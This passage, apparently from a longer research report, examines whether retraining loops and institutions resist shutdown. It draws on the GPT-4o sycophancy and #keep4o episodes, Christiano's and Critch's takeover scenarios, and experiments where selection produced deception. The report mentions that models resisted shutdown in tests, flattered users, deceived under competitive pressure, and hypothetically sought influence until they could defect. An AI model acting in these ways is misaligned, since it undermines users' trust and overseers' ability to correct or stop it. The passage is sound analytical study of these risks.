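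"Switching off" can also mean several things. The bank could withdraw this week's version of its fraud model and go back to last week's. It could drop the model and buy a different one, or keep the model and stop retraining it. It could also close the fraud department. A loop may be easy to stop in one of these ways and very hard in another. For example, going back a version is routine, but a service that faces opponents, such as fraudsters, can't go long without retraining.

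### Locks against intruders

Attackers who break into a computer often try to turn off its security software first, and they can normally do so if they have administrator rights. Many security products therefore include tamper protection, which blocks even that computer's administrators from stopping the software, changing its settings or uninstalling it.

The owner can still turn the protection off. In a company, the security team usually does this from a central management system, for one computer or all of them. On a home computer, the owner can often do it in the program's settings. Tamper protection therefore moves the power to switch off the software from whoever controls the machine to whoever holds the right credentials.

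Tamper protection is different from resisting an authorised owner. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, even though the testers had every right to shut them down. Tamper protection doesn't stop an authorised person from shutting a system down. It can even strengthen the owner's control, as Drexler argued about security in general.

Software that blocks intruders also hinders owners when they can't prove who they are. A company might lose its credentials in a merger, or the only employee who had them might leave. A technician might need to remove faulty software during an outage that has also taken down the management system. In each case, the software blocks a legitimate owner as it would an intruder, although nobody designed it to keep owners out.

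An adaptation loop could make this worse over time. When attackers find a way to disable the product, the vendor blocks it, and technicians may lose a shortcut they used in emergencies. Successful attacks count heavily in the vendor's results, but the time technicians lose may not count at all. The product can then become harder for its owners to disable as a by-product, just as data access rose as a by-product in the Price equation example.

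A vendor could check whether owners are losing control of its software by timing an authorised team as it removes each new release from a hundred test computers, once with the management system and once without. If removal took longer than for earlier releases only when the team worked without the system, the protection would be working as intended. If it also took longer with the system, owners would be losing control.

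### When removal costs more than it saves

Removing a service can break whatever relies on it. At the bank, replacing the fraud service would mean changing and testing every system that uses its scores.

A service can also be hard to give up simply because it is good. To separate the two, suppose that a rival service would save the bank g dollars more each year, that switching would cost s dollars once, and that managers look T years ahead. They will switch only if

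T × g > s.

If the rival saves $2 million more a year and switching costs $5 million, managers who look two years ahead will keep the worse service, while those who look three years ahead will replace it. If three more departments start using the scores and each adds $0.5 million to the cost of switching, the total rises to $6.5 million, and even managers who look three years ahead will keep the worse service. The departments have together protected it from a better rival, although they only wanted useful scores.

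AI companies plan for this kind of dependence. Many businesses build software on OpenAI's models through its API, a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, so that they can test and switch to a replacement. It can act faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. Dependence here mostly delays a model's shutdown, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep the model after its shutdown date.

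### Do public agencies ever die?

Political scientists have studied a similar question about government agencies, which have a reputation for outliving their purpose. The classic study, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976), compared the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in the sample, only 27 had ended.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reached a very different result. It followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure of 59%. The data cover a combined 6,550 years of agency life, so just under 4% of agencies ended in an average year.

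Much of the difference comes from the samples. Kaufman's two lists left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were. Kaufman also covered only agencies inside executive departments, and Lewis cites earlier research suggesting that these may last longer than independent ones.

An invented example shows how strong the first effect can be. Suppose a bank launches ten software tools at the start of every year for 50 years. Five of each year's tools close after two years, and the other five never close. By the end, the bank has closed 240 of its 500 tools, or 48%. An auditor who compares the list of tools running at the end of year 10 with the same list for year 50 will see 270 different tools, of which only 10, or about 4%, have closed. Anyone who judges how permanent AI services are from the old ones still running will overestimate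 their permanence in the same way.

The studies' results also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis left out agencies that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body. But he counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has passed a law to carry it out. Organisations may therefore end fairly often even though their work is much less likely to end.

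Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. An agency is more likely to be closed when its opponents gain power, because they then have both the motive and the authority to close it. By analogy, the bank's fraud service might be safe while the managers who built it stay in charge, and more at risk under their successors.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that ending an agency is irreversible and that replacing it is expensive. But a company that shuts down a model can usually bring it back if it has kept a copy. That makes a shutdown less risky to try, but it also means that people who object can realistically demand that the company reverse it.

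### The chatbot that came back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI updated it repeatedly during that time, partly by showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training on the users' preferences, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

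In its update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Selection in the outer loop worked similarly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers built many candidate versions and tested a handful of the best on some users. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version felt wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose the version based on the user tests.

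The new version flattered people so heavily that they began to mock it. OpenAI changed its instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Stopping this version was easy, partly because the most vocal users hated it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version that replaced it was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the flattery survived because it came in the same version as useful abilities.

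On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and had preferred its warmth.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. Only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, but 52% of them made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats the link as an association.

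In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) looked at 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, changing it for safety becomes harder, both politically and commercially. The sample is small, but OpenAI's reversal fits the argument. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer than the model users wanted back.

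GPT-4o remained available for about six more months. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January.

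OpenAI's stated reasons were that newer models had gained the qualities people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The share was low partly because OpenAI let only paying users choose the model and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. By then, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users.

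Wu's study covers the whole dispute, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, which the protest failed to prevent. Naito had recommended advance warning and a period of overlap to soften the reaction, but users protested even though they had two weeks' warning and six months with both models. Their attachment delayed the shutdown but could not stop a company that had a replacement ready and strong reasons to act.

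### Did user feedback create the attachment?

It is plausible that training on users' reactions made people attached to GPT-4o, and that their attachment then protected it. If so, the loop produced its own protection. In earlier experiments with simulated and real users, chatbots trained on approval learned to please, and Drexler had warned in a 2019 report that competition might favour AI systems with "perversely appealing messages".

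The April update is weak evidence for the loop, however, because it was in use for only a few days and was not part of the model that users fought for in August. The case for the loop depends on the longer history of training on users' preferences.

Other causes were present throughout that history. An OpenAI team that shaped ChatGPT's tone had deliberately made the chatbot warmer and more like a friend over several years. People also had well over a year to get used to GPT-4o. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, many users of the companion app Replika, then built on an earlier OpenAI model, fell in love with their chatbots. Replika may also have learned from its users' reactions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does show that people can become attached to a chatbot without GPT-4o's particular training.

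The reasons users gave fit both explanations. Wu found 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and assigned each post up to two types of reason.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
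| Wider social and ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Training on preferences would directly shape the style of a model's answers. Trust and a shared history could develop with any reasonably pleasant model someone used daily for a year. Complaints about rights concern OpenAI's conduct more than the model's. We also can't tell from these posts how common attachment was, because people who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag.

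A proper test would randomly assign users to one of two chatbots for several months. The chatbots would be identical except that only one had learned from users' preferences. The company would then announce that it was withdrawing both and record how many people in each group objected or offered to pay. Nobody has published such a test for GPT-4o. The feedback loop probably contributed to the style that users liked, but the evidence doesn't establish that it caused their attachment.

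If it did contribute, one of OpenAI's remedies could have mixed effects. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This longer selection horizon should penalise flattery that people soon tire of, but a chatbot that people become attached to may also score very well on long-term satisfaction.

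These accounts show no sign that GPT-4o planned its own defence. The protest studies can't rule this out, because they analysed what people posted and not what the model told them. Researchers with access to the conversations could check whether GPT-4o encouraged users to campaign for it, and whether it did so more often after OpenAI announced the model's retirement.

### What ended and what carried on

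The GPT-4o case looks different at each level of shutdown.

| Level | What OpenAI did | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Withdrew the April 2025 update within days | Almost none, since vocal users disliked it |
| Model in ChatGPT | Removed it in August 2025, restored it, then retired it in February 2026 | Enough for a delay of about six months |
| Model in the API | Set a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for the remaining versions | Customers need time to move |
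| Retraining process | Continued with newer models | Untested |
| Organisation | Continued | Untested |

Withdrawing a version is usually uneventful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

Businesses kept GPT-4o for longer than ordinary users did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, and the API still offers it. But the remaining API versions date from August and November 2024. Wu reports that a later version, the closest to what ChatGPT users had known, left the API on 17 February 2026. The older versions therefore outlasted the one that inspired the devotion by most of a year.

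The protesters were defending a model, not the company behind it. One petition called for Altman's retirement instead of GPT-4o's. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users distinguish their AI companion from the platform that hosts it, and may see the companion as intact but constrained by the company. Lai found that #keep4o users did not think they could take their companion elsewhere, because they saw it as tied to OpenAI's system. People with either attitude can help protect a model while turning against its owner.

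Some of what users valued in GPT-4o also carried over to later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Replacing one source of warmth with another resembles pursuit, but the goal was to keep people using ChatGPT, and managers had set it openly. Pursuing that goal did nothing to keep GPT-4o running.

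OpenAI never tried to stop retraining, so the case doesn't show how hard that would be. It may well be the hardest level for a service with opponents, because fraudsters would keep adapting while the bank's model stayed the same. The bank could test this by freezing the model in one region for a few weeks, with extra analysts on hand, and recording the losses, who asked for retraining to resume, and why. If the requests came mainly from people who were watching losses rise, the loop would be hard to stop because it was useful, but if they came just as quickly in weeks when losses stayed flat, something other than its usefulness would be making it hard to stop.

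## What do stories about institutions chasing proxies show?

The managers who decide whether to keep a loop running have their own targets, such as fraud losses per quarter or daily users. Several writers on AI risk have described futures in which companies and governments pursue such targets with ever better AI, and people lose control even though no single system was trying to take it. These are stories, so they are poor evidence of how likely such a future is. But each depends on a particular causal step that the record of real organisations can support or undermine.

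### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading a voter with helping one. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer quickly. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, expects machine learning to widen this gap, making it far easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to raise people's stated satisfaction than to improve their lives.

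Institutions would then rely on proxies, and at first the proxies would work reasonably well. A company that earns more is often serving its customers better. When it optimizes harder for profit, it finds other ways to earn more, such as manipulating customers or capturing its regulators. A police force can likewise reduce complaints by suppressing them.

People notice such failures and correct the proxy, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. Later in the story, the system grows too complex for people to work out the corrections themselves, so they hand that job to trial and error too, which needs its own measure of success. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Christiano describes the most likely dangerous future as one where very few humans understand the most important domains. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said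 people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose doing so.

People can often still make the corrections. The worst of GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was obvious to anyone who read its answers, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update that caused it. A bank that rewards only "losses prevented" will also hear from customers whose honest payments it blocked. The bank would come closer to Christiano's story if software chose the performance measures as well as the models, and judged each measure by how well it predicted next quarter's profit. Customers who left quietly after a blocked payment might then never appear in any figure a manager saw.

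### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story driven mainly by competition. Technology companies sell software that studies a business's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it direct their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

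The companies' goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines don't.

Critch tells the story several times and changes who does what.

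| Version | What differs |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers, and later engineers |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers, and later managers |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand more reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and put pressure on the rest |
| Fast | Automated organisations trading in a new digital currency go through similar stages in months |

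The stories always end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process" and illustrates it with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, but different people may be at the front at different times. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explains that roles and market structure predict the result better than facts about particular firms do.

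Critch suspects that behind any robust process there is a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A thermostat, for example, returns a room to the same temperature whichever window someone opens. In the production web, competition is the control loop, because it eliminates slower ways of producing things. If banks fail to keep up, companies can switch to a digital currency or an automated bank, and either way people no longer manage the money.

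Critch nevertheless declines to call the process an agent, because the label would confuse more than it helps. For readers who want to use it anyway, the post gives an informal definition: the process must cut across the boundaries of its members, and it must tend to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. This is weaker than Jørgensen and colleagues' test, which also requires a group's behaviour to fit the maximisation of some utility function. The definition doesn't require planning, but it comes close to describing the pursuit of power, because a control loop that pursued power would also find a second route after someone closed the first.

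A shorter story in the same post is about human approval. Two countries each promise total retaliation and build a system to detect attacks. In one version the system retaliates by itself, and in the other people decide based on its reports. A false alarm leads to the same war in both. The bank's manager could be in a similar position, because a person who approves releases using only the loop's own figures adds little protection against errors in those figures.

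The repeated ending is weaker evidence than it looks because Critch wrote every version. The agreement shows only that he could imagine several ways to reach that ending. Whether competition would rule out other endings depends on how much firms lose by being slow to change.

### Do firms have to be efficient?

In a review that appears in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi considered Critch's post among the most important ever written on its subject but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. In the discussion that followed, Shimi objected mainly to the assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, arguing that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

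Economists have found that markets tolerate a great deal of inefficiency. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. In *Does Management Matter?*, a 2013 experiment, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to large Indian textile firms, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms could have adopted most of the recommended practices earlier, and the researchers concluded that a lack of information was the main reason they hadn't.

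These results suggest that the control loop in Critch's story is loose, at least in ordinary industries. A firm could keep human managers for years, at some cost, and survive. The results don't show that it could do so forever, or that the gap between firms would stay at a factor of two if automation made some of them a hundred times faster.

A fraud service can perform badly for less time than a textile mill before it suffers for it. Fraudsters can exploit a weakness within hours, whereas a rival bank might take years to win away customers. But fraudsters put direct pressure on the bank only to stop fraud, not to gather data or spend more. A cheaper defence that used less data would satisfy this control loop equally well.

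### Would an aligned firm still serve its owners?

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the production web in the comments on Critch's post. Kosoy thought the software in it was misaligned in the usual sense, because it did not serve its users' goals. Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would aim to maximise production. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and produce about as efficiently as any other, but its owners would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food ran short, its software would work as hard to secure food as it had to secure electricity.

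Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The board finds that the meetings slow the company, so it tells the software to act without them, even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards never manage to agree to do so.

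This dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means. Christiano counts software that keeps a board content while drifting from what the board wants as a central example. The rest is about how much people would have to give up to stay in control. Christiano thinks it is very little, and calculated from savings rates that those who gave it up would lose ground only slowly. Critch expects small advantages to add up before anyone regulates them.

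At the bank, the manager's approval corresponds to the board meeting. Suppose approval delays each new version by two days, the old version lets through an extra $20,000 of fraud a day, and the bank releases 50 versions a year. Approval then costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of earnings for a bank that earns $500 million a year from cards, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. The smaller bank would have a much stronger reason to shorten the step, even if the people running both banks valued oversight equally.

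Christiano's objection also assumes that owners want what is good for them as people. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that companies usually aim to raise their share price, and that a shareholder may also be a customer the company exploits or a neighbour it poisons. The bank's shareholders have accounts too, so a fraud service could serve them well as investors while collecting more information about them than they would choose to give.

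### Does the main danger come from agents after all?

One commenter on Critch's post agreed that some serious problems don't involve agency but thought the biggest ones do, and called the post a distraction from them. Christiano's essay partly supports this view. Its first part, about proxies, ends with people slowly losing influence, while its second, about patterns that seek to expand their own influence, ends with a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover.

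Influence-seeking patterns can survive training because performing well is a good way to gain influence. A system that seeks influence will therefore score well until it has enough to stop cooperating. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. One reason to expect it is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a few match what the developers intended. But training modifies successful systems gradually, so a system might learn to do the right thing before it was capable enough to gain anything by pretending.

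Christiano says the concern applies whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy, and whether the trial and error is gradient descent or engineers adjusting an automated company. An adaptation loop therefore isn't exempt just because it is distributed. But the argument requires patterns that understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to specific goals, so if it applies to anything at the bank, it applies to the language-model agents that run the retraining. Christiano also suggests that avoiding end-to-end optimization may help, because people then understand more of the reasoning that emerges. A loop with separate data, testing and approval teams already has some of this protection.

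### Institutions that need people less

The third account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives people influence beyond their formal rights, since they can strike, quit or refuse an order. If AI does the same work more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

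Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread between institutions. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. People who tried to correct the economy through politics would find that political power had shifted too.

The argument assumes that institutions respond less to people they no longer need. Oil states offer a rough test, because a government with oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with more authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Countries that rely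 on oil may have been less democratic for other reasons. Retired people also seem to contradict the argument, since they do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many democracies. However, they still vote, and other people expect to retire one day.

Something similar could happen on a small scale at the bank. Analysts label doubtful payments, and they can also complain to a manager that the model treats some customers unfairly. If the bank automates most decisions and halves the team, it loses some of these informal objections, and the analysts lose influence without anyone having to take it from them deliberately. The bank could check for this by recording who first raised each serious problem with the service, and whether problems took longer to be noticed as the team shrank.

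### A charity that outlived its disease

In the 1940 article *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves, although the organisation adopted those rules as means to something else. An official who refuses to help someone because a form is incomplete is following a proxy, the rule, at the expense of the rule's purpose.

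The best-known case in the wider literature on changing goals is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through a campaign called the March of Dimes and paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial found effective in 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. The foundation turned to birth defects and other conditions in 1958 rather than closing, and it still exists as the March of Dimes.

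David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, described such changes as goal succession, although this one looks like self-preservation by an organisation that had lost its purpose. Members had come to value the organisation as a way of doing good together, and a new disease let them carry on. Unlike Merton's officials, who sacrificed the original goal to a rule, the foundation had largely achieved its goal. Its leaders also chose the new goal openly, and babies with birth defects did need help.

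The case is famous partly because the organisation survived. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, declined after the government introduced its own pensions. Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study, *Organizational Transformation*, describes how the movement's leaders turned to social events and to selling vitamins and other products while most of the members drifted away. The leaders had every incentive to keep the organisation going but lacked the means. Research on American agencies similarly shows that many of them end.

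A fraud-detection service rarely outlives its purpose, because there is always more fraud. The closest parallel would be a sharp fall in one kind of fraud, for example after a bank introduces a more secure card. If the service then moved to another kind of fraud that was growing, its usefulness would explain the move. It would be more suspicious if the team kept its data and budget by offering to score customers for marketing, especially if its managers had turned down similar requests while fraud was high.

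### The bureaucrat who wants a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen proposed a more precise account of why public agencies grow. Officials want larger budgets because salaries, prestige and power tend to rise with them. An agency knows what its services cost, but the legislature that pays for them does not, so the agency can offer a single package of services at a single price for the legislature to accept or refuse.

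In a simple version, a quantity Q of services is worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and costs cQ + dQ² to provide. The best quantity is the one at which an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d).

An agency that wants the largest possible budget will keep expanding until the whole package is worth only what it costs:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c) / (b + d).

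This is exactly twice the best quantity, as long as the legislature still wants more at that point. For example, if a is 12, c is 4, and b and d are both 1, the best quantity is 2, which costs $12 million and is worth $20 million. The agency provides 4, which costs $32 million and is worth $32 million, so the public gains nothing overall.

Researchers have had more success testing the parts of this argument than the prediction of doubled output, because nobody can directly observe what services are worth to a legislature. The evidence collected in André Blais and Stéphane Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) shows that agencies commonly ask for more money, but the evidence that officials gain personally from growth, or control the size of their budgets, is much weaker. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap's *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989) found little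 connection between an American federal agency's growth and its employees' pay. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared senior federal officials with the general public and found that the officials wanted less government spending in most areas.

Niskanen also revised the theory, arguing in later work that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the money left over after they have provided what the legislature expects. This matches power better, since money that an agency must spend on fixed duties gives it little freedom. It also suggests that the bank should record how much its fraud team can spend as it likes, as well as what the service costs per payment.

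The bank's finance office can avoid much of the problem in the model by asking outside vendors for prices, comparing the fraud team's spending with actual losses, and paying for two of five proposed projects. But the team still knows more about the threats than anyone else. If it says losses will double without a new data feed, finance may have no independent way to check.

### Training models to win customers and votes

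El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* is the most direct experiment on the first part of Christiano's story. In its simulated contests, small open language models wrote competing messages, another model played the audience and chose between them, and training reinforced the winning messages. The researchers then compared each trained model with the original, with these main results:

| Contest | Gain from training | What rose with it |
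|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The deception appeared even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Nobody rewarded lying directly, so this is good evidence that selecting for a measured result can produce behaviour the developers told the model to avoid. The harms also grew proportionally faster than the gains. A company that looked only at sales would see a modest improvement and might not suspect the harms.

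The 188.6% rise means that disinformation nearly tripled, but the increase may be small in absolute terms if the starting level was low. More importantly, the audiences were simulated. Real customers return faulty products, warn each other and sometimes sue, and a seller that cheats them may lose later sales. The experiment included none of these consequences. It therefore tests whether optimizing a proxy produces deception, but not whether people would notice and correct the proxy, which Christiano's larger story depends on.

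It is also weak evidence about the production web. The models competed for an audience, but no company went out of business for staying honest, and no rival had to copy the winner. A follow-up could let simulated companies choose each round whether to keep a truthfulness check that costs them some sales. Researchers could vary the cost to find the point at which most companies drop the check, and test whether an agreement to keep it would hold.

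### A loop with an owner, a budget and an off switch

A single company's retraining loop has almost the same problem with proxies, because retraining also keeps whatever scores well. The company has one advantage over society at large, which is that a single committee can change the measure, but this helps only if someone outside the loop notices that the measure has failed.

Critch's argument applies less well to the bank's loop, because the board can tell every team in it to stop, whereas nobody in a market has the authority to stop every company. Replacing the head of fraud might change nothing, but changing what the board rewards could redirect the whole process. The board is still under competitive pressure, which affects the loop through the budget. The strength of that pressure depends on how much slowing the loop would cost the bank, which the bank can work out.

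Critch also stresses that some robust processes are good, citing organisations with exceptional safety records. A bank could deliberately build such a process by making data feeds and system permissions expire unless the privacy office renewed them. Access would then tend to shrink no matter who held the jobs, unless the office renewed everything automatically.

The argument from *Gradual Disempowerment* is the hardest to apply to retraining loops. A bank that automates its analysts' work still has owners with legal control, and they keep that control over the loop even if it needs fewer employees. But the owners may lose knowledge, since fewer people inside the bank would understand the service well enough to tell them when to use the off switch.

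Comparing public agencies with firms could help separate the effect of competition from that of opponents. A tax authority's fraud detector faces people who adapt to it, just as a bank's does, but the authority has no rivals that could take its taxpayers. Researchers could follow both kinds of fraud-detection service for several years and compare how much data, access and discretionary money each gained per case it handled. If the banks' services gained these much faster, the market pressure Critch describes would be a likely cause. If the tax authorities' services gained them as fast, competition between firms could not be the main explanation, and adapting opponents or Niskanen's budget-seeking officials would become more likely explanations.

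## Is distributed optimization too weak to matter?

Competition can shape a bank's fraud service only if it is strong enough to determine which practices survive, and choices made in the outer loop matter only if their effects accumulate. Both pressures could exist and still be too slow, too narrow or too easy to restrain to make a service powerful.

### How quickly does a small advantage spread?

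In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano argued that such pressures are slow. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and he saves only 95%, his share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

The fall is smaller still if wealth grows in proportion to saving. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the smaller saver's wealth grows by a factor of

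10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the share falls to about 69% of its starting value. Halving it would take growth of about 28 million-fold. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. If people can keep control of AI at so low a cost, competition will hardly punish them for doing so.

The result depends on caution slowing growth only slightly. If the economy grows by 5% a year and caution holds one firm to 1%, the firm's share falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value over the same 10,000-fold growth. The effect of the bank's approval step could be anywhere between these two cases. In the earlier example, the step cost a large bank 0.4% of its card earnings and a small one 20%. Suppose those percentages stay the same and each bank's growth rate is proportional to the earnings it has left. While rivals without the step grow tenfold,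 the large bank loses about 1% of its size relative to them and the small one about 37%. At 5% a year, tenfold growth takes 47 years.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run but expected small advantages to matter early on. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them begins to put efficiency first, too gradually to alarm the leaders of either culture. That culture becomes more productive and starts to threaten the other, which then allows a similar group to grow. Critch also expected people who wanted more influence to copy the efficient group or invest in it, since that would often be the easiest way to gain it.

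Copying can spread a practice much faster than growth can. Suppose 1% of banks have dropped the approval step. Each year, every bank that still has the step looks at one other bank at random, and if that bank has dropped it, the first bank has a one-in-five chance of dropping it too. Half of all banks will have dropped the step after about 25 years. If the practice spread only because banks without the step grew faster, with a gap like the one between saving 99% and 95%, those banks would have to grow about 10⁴⁹-fold to go from 1% of the market to half.

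Christiano asked why the ruthless group would initially be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human welfare can invest for the future too. He accepted that the group would have an advantage once it was ahead and others were copying it. At the bank, skipping approval would save $2 million a year, which answers his question and gives Critch's mechanism an initial advantage to act on. But the banks would also have to overlook whatever errors the manager had been catching.

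Inside a loop, better versions normally spread by copying. In an outer loop, engineers can install a successful model everywhere at the next release, so it doesn't have to outgrow the others. Even in the slower Price equation example, the version with the most data access reached 91% of installations after 50 rounds, or about a year if rounds are weekly. Christiano's calculation is therefore good evidence that careful banks can survive, but it provides little evidence about how fast one bank's service can change.

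### The best of twenty versions

A loop that copies successful variants quickly may still find few worth copying. Suppose engineers build 20 variants of the fraud model each week and keep the one with the best results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this selection departs from releasing a variant at random. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each variant's release, then average over the variants released. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

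Let u be the share of possible variants that a given variant beats. Without selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of N variants falls below a given value only if all N do, so its probability density at u is N × u^(N−1). For the best variant, the average of log u is −1/N, and the divergence is

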